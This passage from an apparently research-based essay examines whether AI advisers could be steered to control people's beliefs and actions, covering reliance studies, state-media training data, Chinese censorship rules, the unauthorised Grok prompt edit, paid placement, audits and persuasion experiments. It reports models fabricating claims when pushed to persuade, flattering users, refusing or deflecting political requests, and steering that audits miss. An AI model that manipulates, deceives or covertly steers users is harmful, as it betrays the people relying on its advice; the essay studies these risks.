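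Of the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The 16-point gap between the groups is therefore better evidence of extra compliance than the 75.6%. Some of the control group's reported compliance probably came from easy suggestions, and some from people telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since nobody checked what participants had done. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how many would have made the same changes unprompted.

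Discussing a personal problem with the AI did not leave people better off than chatting about hobbies. Those who discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being right after the conversation, and the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. If the result holds more widely, people will act on AI advice whether or not it helps them, and a controller would not need to offer them much benefit in return.

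### Why AI gets a hearing

Earlier research found that people sometimes trust a computer less than its accuracy deserves, which is called "algorithm aversion", and sometimes more. When a message challenges their political views, people seem more receptive if it comes from a machine than from a person. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read a message arguing against their view on an issue such as vaccination. The text was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some readers that a person had written it and others that an AI had.

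Readers who thought an AI had written the message were more open to it, more willing to share the arguments and look for more of them, and less hostile towards the other side. Being more open to the message does not mean they accepted it. Tormala's explanation is that people expect a human opponent to be uninformed, biased and out to win, but think AI is well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade them. If the AI were steering readers, at least the last of those beliefs would be false, but the steering would give them no reason to drop it.

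Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, also found that people viewed AI advice favourably, but did not find that it changed their behaviour. Some of the 572 participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize, which they had a real chance of winning, between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the AI as 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers and its advice as 0.91 standard deviations more convincing. But they gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance.

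The experiment is good evidence that trust alone doesn't change behaviour, but it doesn't show that people ignore AI advice they trust. Nobody had told the AI to push for anything, so the experiment leaves open what a trusted adviser with an aim could do. When the AI did suggest a sum, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The same model gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20 when asked directly, outside a conversation. In conversation it adapted to the person, and 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47% of the humans. Participants who saw their adviser as more agreeable also tended to see it as less manipulative.

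Repeated use may strengthen trust. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had access to the person's earlier conversations, one had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and one had neither. In all three groups, people came to see the model as more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and reported taking more of its advice. The increase in reported advice-taking was small, at about 0.08 standard deviations a day.

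People with either personalised version were less receptive to its advice on the first day, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD, possibly because it seemed presumptuous, and the gap narrowed later. Personalisation also did not make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. These results fit poorly with Amodei's picture of an agent that gains enormous power from knowing its user, but five days is very short compared with the years he has in mind.

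By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the AI for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable with human advisers, which could make it harder for those advisers to correct a slanted answer. Similarly, a healthcare experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found that patients with access to a chatbot reported less intention to follow medical advice, although some of the survey estimates were imprecise. The paper attributes the direction of the chatbot's effects to defensive guardrails that developers built in during training, so a company's choices may have changed how patients behaved without anyone intending to steer them.

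### Handing over judgement

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) examines the lasting effects of advice, beyond whether someone follows it once. Cognitive offloading is using something outside the mind to save mental effort, such as storing passwords on a computer. Belief offloading is using an outside source to form, maintain or revise a belief, which then guides what the person does. The paper sets three conditions for belief offloading.

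- **Uptake:** the person comes to hold the belief partly because of what the AI said.
- **Formation:** they reason from it or act on it.
- **Integration:** it lasts, and goes on shaping their thinking in other situations.

The paper gives the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. The chatbot suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and the newcomer shops there for months, coming to seem, and feel, like part of a "posh" set they never chose to join. Someone who asked for a shop with good prices and quality would have a standard for judging the answer, and the paper treats that kind of request as ordinary cognitive offloading.

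The example is a little odd because it begins with a shopping habit rather than a belief, and the paper is inconsistent about whether all three conditions are necessary. But it identifies a form of dependence that weight on advice misses. A person can depend on the AI for a belief while feeling that they worked it out themselves, so asking whether they trust AI would not reveal the dependence. A test would have to establish what they would have believed without the AI. The paper proposes the concept but does not measure how common it is.

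*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to a measurement. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used software to screen 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that a user might form a false picture of reality, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. The most common severe kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with higher rates in subjects such as relationships.

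The researchers found that some users asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and instructions on when to send the messages, and the users appeared to use them with little or no change. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Claude also told people that someone in their life was "toxic" or "narcissistic" and advised them on what to do about the relationship. A few users later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". Even so, users rated conversations with moderate or severe signs of the problem more favorably than average. Such conversations seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, at least among those with user feedback, but the researchers do not know why.

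*Who's in Charge?* mostly measures the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what users did next. It also explicitly separates harm from deference, so it doesn't count users who accept sound advice without checking it and are content with the result. The one-in-a-thousand figure therefore doesn't estimate how often people show the ordinary deference that a controller would depend on.

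### Distrust, and good advice

Most Americans say they don't trust AI. In YouGov's poll, 58% trusted it little or not at all, and in Quinnipiac's, 76% thought they could trust it hardly ever or only some of the time. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) asked what would make people likely to consider information factual. Verification by an AI came last, with 9% calling it very likely to convince them and 66% not likely. People are also wary of AI companies, which could use such advice to control them. In research by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans trusted these companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

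These answers are hard to reconcile with the experiments, in which people gave AI advisers more credit than human ones. Part of the explanation may be that polls include the many people who seldom use AI, while the experiments exposed everyone to it. A person can also distrust AI in general and still believe a clear, patient answer about their own rash. Behaviour matters more to the reliance premise than stated attitudes, and so far people seem to act with more trust than they report. Their distrust could still matter, because it might make them quick to abandon an adviser after a scandal.

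People also reject some AI advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoyed thinking hard were best at resisting. Anyone trying to control people through AI advice would therefore need an AI that gives decent reasons, which current models can do.

Another objection is that much reliance on AI is sensible. Taha Choukhmane, an economist at MIT Sloan, found that following AI financial advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the optimum in standard economic models. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, adds that the advice often fails to adjust properly after a shock such as unemployment, and that it varies with how people ask. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts preferred AI answers on well-being to the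 top-voted advice on Reddit, though this is not a demanding comparison. In the British trial, human reviewers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks users are being foolish. But it doesn't weaken the reliance premise, which is only that people defer, whether or not they are wrong to.

### Agents

Advice has an effect only if the user acts on it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as buying, booking or writing, acts on the user's behalf. If someone tells an agent to order a washing machine for under £400, the agent selects and orders one, and whoever steers the agent can influence which one. In the earlier formula, the weight on advice is then 1 unless the user intervenes.

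The Claude records show limited early delegation. Political conversations mostly ended in an explanation, but when people asked for help with government filings, Claude prepared a document or took an action about half the time. Users who sent its romantic messages word for word were already close to delegating, although they still sent the messages themselves. Many agents could ask for approval before acting, but a person who approves without reading is deferring to the AI in much the same way.

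Delegation is limited as a means of control because people must first hand over the task, and they will notice if the agent books the wrong hotel. They are less likely to notice a slant in something they never read closely. *Who's in Charge?* describes a hypothetical person who values a forest and knows that a development would destroy it, but has no time to write to the authorities. An AI drafts the public comment and gets the person's position wrong. The authorities then receive the wrong view under the person's name, even though the person's beliefs and values haven't changed. A controller who steered such an agent could send a council many comments supporting an incinerator in the names of residents who had not changed their minds about it.

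## Who can steer an AI adviser, and who would notice

The steering premise is that someone can push an AI adviser's answers in a direction they choose, and can keep doing it. The first part is fairly easy to support. Researchers and journalists have found slanted answers that arose at several stages of the process that produces them, although in some cases nobody seems to have intended the slant. Whether someone can keep steering the answers depends on who notices and whether they can do anything about it.

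### Training data

Developers collect text that other people write, and a government that controls its press produces a great deal of it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced how such text gets from Chinese newspapers into chatbots' answers. They searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages that matched about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking official websites would leave most of this material in place.

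Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests they had seen the text in training.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by training Llama 2, an open model, on additional scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model described China as an autocracy, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described it as a democratic country. Training on other Chinese text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less strongly. The researchers also put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English.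 Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50%, the rate expected by chance, on questions unrelated to China. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

Nobody outside the companies can retrain ChatGPT without state media in its training data to see what would change, and Waight and colleagues accept that each result has other possible explanations. Together the results are persuasive, but they are better evidence of influence than of steering, because the researchers believe the effect has so far been unintentional. A government that tried to produce it on purpose would have to wait for developers to collect its text and train a new model, and could not be sure how the model would answer. But the effect would be hard to undo, because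 developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular documents from a trained model without damaging it.

Developers have more direct control because they can filter the text before training a model on it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data, partly by topic. They argued that on subjects such as LGBT rights, Russian law has suppressed every view except the state's. That seems a good reason to filter, but the example also shows how much discretion developers have, and someone using the finished model cannot tell what they removed.

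### Post-training under state rules

Developers control post-training too, but a government can steer a model's answers by telling developers how to train it. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require public AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and they ban content that incites subversion or harms "the nation's image". A company that discovers illegal output has to stop it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Inspectors can also require companies to explain where their training data came from and how staff labelled it.

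Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

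The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability cannot fully explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four Chinese models released before the rules took effect. But it has academic origins, which might explain why it refused less, and Pan and Xu say that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

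A September 2026 experiment isolated the role of China more precisely. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed. These are the refusal rates in English:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
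|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four developed in the US | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. General caution cannot explain the difference, because the activity was the same. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government (54% against 24%). Earlier research found the same pattern in Chinese internet censorship, which allows much criticism but suppresses posts that could lead to collective action.

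The models were cruder than the censors, though, and refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. One explanation Liu and colleagues consider is that companies block too much because they face penalties for blocking too little. If so, the state does not get quite the steering it wants, and it loses criticism from which it could have learned what people were unhappy about.

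None of this shows whether the restriction comes from training data, post-training or a separate filter. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) identified one such filter at Moonshot, the company behind Kimi. The filter blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before the model could answer. The location matters because a filter affects only the company's own service, while a restriction trained into an open model is copied along with the model.

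Refusal is a limited way to steer people. It can deprive them of information or help, but it doesn't give them a new belief, and they can see that they got no answer. Deflection is closer to the steering the argument describes, because it looks like an answer. Deflections, such as referring the user to official channels, made up 23% of the Chinese models' replies to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

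### The system prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa regardless of what they had asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a question about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. After ignoring reporters for more than a day, xAI announced that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, had directed it to give "a specific response on a political topic".

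Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. xAI promised further checks and, IT-Online reported, began publishing Grok's system prompts so the public could review each change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

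The case shows how little effort this kind of steering takes. Whoever edited the prompt changed Grok's answers across a major social network before most Americans were awake. The only evidence of who did it is xAI's own account, but if that is right, Grok was steered by someone inside the company who got past its safeguards, rather than by the company itself.

The Grok episode is weaker evidence that anyone could steer an AI adviser for long. People noticed because Grok brought up South Africa in response to unrelated questions, such as one about baseball. A prompt that altered only answers about South Africa would have been much harder to notice. Only the episodes that someone catches become public, so they tend to make steering look clumsier than it may be. But the lack of known cases of subtle steering doesn't show that it is common.

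Changing a system prompt leaves a record inside the company, and xAI could say to the quarter-hour when the change happened. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders see the instructions, but not what the model learned in training.

### Choice of sources

When an AI adviser searches the web, anyone can write the pages it finds, but its operator controls how it selects among them, and users see little of that process. EU DisinfoLab summarises a Berlin study that put 675 queries to five AI systems in Germany and criticised the lack of transparency in how the systems choose news sources.

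Outsiders can use this route to steer an adviser they don't own. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated showed a supposed former student falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Independent researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos.

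Almost 24 hours later, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, and the AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. In Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), published on 21 October, the real Zyon Lewis denied being the man in the video.

The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the failure to a data void, which is a subject or period that reliable sources haven't covered. Whoever publishes first then supplies the answer. The Council adds that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots. This still counts as steering, because the group chose the belief it wanted to spread, even if it didn't plan for chatbots to repeat it.

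Outsiders seem to have only patchy control, however. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test in which NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories. A researcher interviewed by NPR had found that AI tools make more such errors when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones.

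Fact-checking does not always solve the problem. Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after it published its corrections. Still, outsiders probably have the least influence over an adviser on well-covered subjects and the most in the first hours of a new story. Such limited influence is a poor way to control what a population believes, but even a day of it can matter just before an election.

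Citations are the most useful trace this route leaves. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports that researchers found chatbots, including Gemini, citing a pro-Russian outlet under EU sanctions. The researchers could detect this because the chatbots' links were visible.

### Paid placement

OpenAI and Microsoft's documented practice is to sell ad space near their chatbots' answers, not to sell the answers themselves. OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compares the large platforms' official rules, ads may appear below answers for people on the free and cheapest plans, labeled and visibly separated. OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Microsoft also keeps sponsored material apart from the answer, and Anthropic has said that Claude will carry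 no ads or paid product placements.

AI models would probably follow an operator's instructions to favour a sponsor's product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which an operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight. Tang and Shin argue in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026) that users would probably miss such advertising.

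*Just Ask for a Table* also tests short requests that users can make to defend themselves. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table presumably helps because it shows users the cheaper flight and its price. Political advice has no price to compare, so a table may help less when someone asks about tax policy.

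### Motives and restraints

Advertisers want sales, and the companies that run AI advisers want advertising revenue. OpenAI says ads help pay for the infrastructure behind its free service. Companies also have political interests. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) chose universal basic income for their field experiment on persuasion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, partly because AI developers have shown an interest in it. They reason that a company is more likely to steer users towards a policy it favours than to steer them on abortion, where it has no obvious stake. By that reasoning, auditors should look most closely at what advisers say about AI regulation, copyright and their own makers. Governments have different aims at home and abroad. The Chinese rules protect the state from organising by its own citizens, while Storm-1516 needed only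 to make Texans think worse of one candidate, not to make them like Russia.

Published rules are one restraint. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out how each company wants its models to behave, and both companies have said that their models should not push the company's own interests. Under the Model Spec, as quoted by NPR, the assistant "should focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources". Employees can cite these documents when a manager asks for a slant, and outsiders can test the models against them. But the company writes the rules, interprets them and can change them. Rules can also be broken. xAI said that the edit to Grok violated its internal policies, but those policies did not prevent the edit.

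Law can go further. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A regulator has to establish several things, however:

- the technique materially distorted people's behaviour, or was meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
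- it led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- it caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The adviser that lies about an incinerator's pollution could well meet these conditions. One that mentions the jobs but leaves out the air-quality study would be much harder to prosecute, since a regulator would have to show that the omission was deceptive and changed what residents did. A slant that changed only their opinions might not count, because the article concerns decisions and harm. The article also doesn't prohibit honest, open steering, and probably shouldn't. Laws can also require companies to steer people, as the Chinese measures do.

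A company that steers its users may also lose them. Velez and colleagues argue that a chatbot that raises a political topic unprompted risks being detected and used less, and that open persuasion would be more likely to provoke a backlash. This is plausible, but they did not measure how many users a company would lose. Users would also have to find out, care, and have another adviser to turn to. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, and its rules require the authorities to act against foreign services that do not comply.

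### How an audit works

Steering an AI adviser affects users only by changing the answers they get, and outsiders can ask for answers too. This makes steering easier to investigate than a secret meeting or a private payment. In a typical audit, researchers write a fixed set of questions, ask an adviser each one many times because its answers vary, and have people or software rate the replies with the name of the system hidden.

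Auditors can also detect slants far too small for a user to see. Suppose an adviser favours the incinerator in half of its answers, and a controller raises this to 55%. No resident who asks once could tell. An auditor who sampled answers before and after the change would need roughly

answers in each round = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share of answers that favour the incinerator and d is the size of the change. This gives the auditor about an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. Here it comes to 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or 1,600 answers, which software can collect easily. A change of one percentage point would take 40,000.

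Comparing an AI adviser's answers over time works best when a controller intervenes after launch, because answers about one subject may shift while the rest stay the same. Decode39 reports that NewsGuard's repeated audits of Claude found no citations of Iranian state-affiliated media until after the US–Iran war began, when they found one case. That single case might only reflect a change in what was on the web. Comparing answers over time also cannot reveal a slant that was there from the beginning.

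Comparing models can reveal political steering. *InfoOps Bench* tested 19 models on requests involving ordinary political claims and claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the ordinary requests and 18% of those critical of China. For ten models, the two rates differed by less than ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests critical of China and 70% of the ordinary ones, so its refusals looked like broad political caution rather than protection of Beijing.

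There is no neutral model to compare AI advisers with, so a slant common to all of them would not stand out. Developers from different countries also differ in many ways at once. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region affects its training data, languages and moderation rules, and that outsiders can hardly separate these influences.

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the same model and changing one detail. Liu and colleagues tried both methods. When they compared Chinese and American models on political and other harmful requests, they found an 18-point difference that could easily have been chance, and it vanished when they left out two of the American models. When they changed only the city names, the gap was 62 points. Waight and colleagues also changed a single detail, the language.

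Companies often object that auditors ask unusual questions. Google told NPR that its test queries were "rare" and unlike normal use, and half of them did assume that a false story was true. Waight and colleagues addressed this objection by repeating their test with real users' questions, including some from ChatGPT conversations, and found the same slant.

### What audits miss

Omissions are hard to audit because the auditor has to know what is missing. Counting refusals would miss the 23% of Chinese-language replies that deflected. Pan and Xu therefore decided in advance what a correct answer had to contain. They required an answer about Gao Yu, for example, to include the facts that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. This works when everyone agrees which facts are essential, but less well for the incinerator, where people could disagree about whether a complete answer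 has to include the air-quality study.

Personalised answers are hard to audit because an auditor with a new account sees only what the adviser tells new users. Someone with two years of saved conversations may get a different answer to the same question. Auditors could ask volunteers to share their conversations, but volunteers may not be representative of other users. Personalised advertising raises a similar problem, so *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads as well as what they contain.

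Outsiders usually cannot put questions to an adviser that a ministry or a company runs for its own staff. These private deployments matter most for the version of the argument in which someone steers a government's leaders. In that case, only the staff and the system's supplier are in a position to notice. Detection can also depend on when someone checks. NewsGuard caught the Talarico answers because it checked the morning after the video appeared, and a monthly audit would probably have missed them.

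An audit can show that an AI adviser's answers are slanted without showing who caused the slant or whether it was deliberate. The slant that Waight and colleagues found looks from the outside much like one that a controller had ordered. Telling the two apart usually takes evidence from inside the company, such as records of prompt changes or an employee willing to talk.

To stop the steering, discovery also has to have consequences. xAI reversed the change to Grok once people noticed, because the change was embarrassing and the company did not want to defend it. But companies still have to comply with the Chinese restrictions, even though the government published the rules itself and researchers have measured the refusals several times.

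## How far one conversation changes beliefs and actions

Researchers have tested the effect premise mostly under conditions that favour the AI. They pay people to talk to it for about ten minutes, tell it which side to argue, and keep everyone else out of the conversation. An AI that couldn't change minds in this setting would be unlikely to do it anywhere. But the setting also puts the AI at a disadvantage, because participants have no history with it. The experiments therefore mostly measure how well it argues, and leave out any extra influence that an adviser might gain from years of good answers.

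Three of the main studies share a lead author, Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, and all three recruited participants through the same online platform. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### Facts, training and personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 language models on 707 political issues. British participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them of one side, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in the average condition participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than the control group did. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more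 persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Sources differ on how many people took part in the study. The preprint gives 76,977 participants and the press release on EurekAlert! gives nearly 77,000, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives more than 42,000. The larger number adds together the samples from three experiments, so it probably counts some people more than once. The smaller number is safer to use, and it is still very large for this kind of research.

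Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Post-training could make a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as one version of GPT-4o, but added only 0.6 points to the effect of the big companies' own models.

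Personalization made the models only slightly more persuasive, by an average of 0.43 points, and no method gained a full point. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on that information plus details such as age, gender and party. These results don't support Amodei's worry about an agent that knows its user intimately, although a short questionnaire reveals much less about a person than years of conversation would.

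Facts, or things that looked like facts, worked best. The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. AI models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, which the paper calls information density, explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points.

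Fact-checking software, which mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with everything tuned for persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began on the other side, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to make more and more claims runs out of true ones and starts making claims up, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

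The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. These findings would probably be convenient for a controller, because the most useful methods are post-training and a line in the system prompt. An operator can already change both, and neither requires data about individual users.

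### Candidates and ballot measures

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether AI can shift loyalty to a candidate, which might be harder to change than an opinion about policy. During national elections in the US, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. Simon reports that the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video ads do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the effects at several times those of typical political ads, though such ads usually have small effects. On a Massachusetts ballot measure, people who began as sceptics moved by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

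Facts and evidence again seem to account for most of the persuasion. PsyPost also reports that the models made more false statements when arguing for right-wing candidates than for left-wing ones. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this study and the 19-model one, Vargiu and Nai warn that AI persuasion can therefore spread errors unevenly even when the model is instructed to be truthful. This kind of political slant can arise without anyone directing the model to produce it.

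Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Users of a steered adviser would have no such warning and might be less guarded.

### AI against expert humans

A skilled human might be just as persuasive given nine minutes with a willing listener. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 text conversations between 6,923 people and either an AI or a human persuader. In the first three of their four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions without being told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

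The researchers took several steps to strengthen the human side. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and hired the best. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, they hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

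| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human beat the AI's average. The most persuasive, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Some people change their answer the second time they are asked, whoever they talk to, so the difference between the AI and human figures is more informative than the 48% alone.

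Coaching didn't help the debaters much. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

The researchers then made the AI write shorter messages and wait before sending them. The debaters had averaged about 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When the AI was held to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the effect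 on opinion, with an R² of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

This is the best evidence that AI persuades by volume, because the AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers reduced the volume. But they reduced speed and length together, so they can't tell which mattered more. It is also unclear why volume works. Each claim may persuade the listener a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to that listener, or a long list may look like a strong case.

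Under a stricter definition, persuasion is rational only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. These conversations left little time for scrutiny. They lasted a median of 14 minutes, so 37 claims is roughly one every 23 seconds. Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

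All of these conversations were typed and took place between strangers. The humans could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and some of them might be more persuasive face to face. Barnes thought friends and partners had far more influence than strangers, and the experiment doesn't show that an AI could be more persuasive than friends and partners.

AIhub describes another study by Rand and colleagues, in which AI arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought the chatbot was a human expert. Both results suggest that the content of the messages accounted for much of the effect. Trust in AI might add to it, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

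### How quickly the change fades

The effect premise requires either that changes last or that the adviser renews them before they fade. In the 19-model study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with experts, 2,782 participants answered a follow-up survey in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero.

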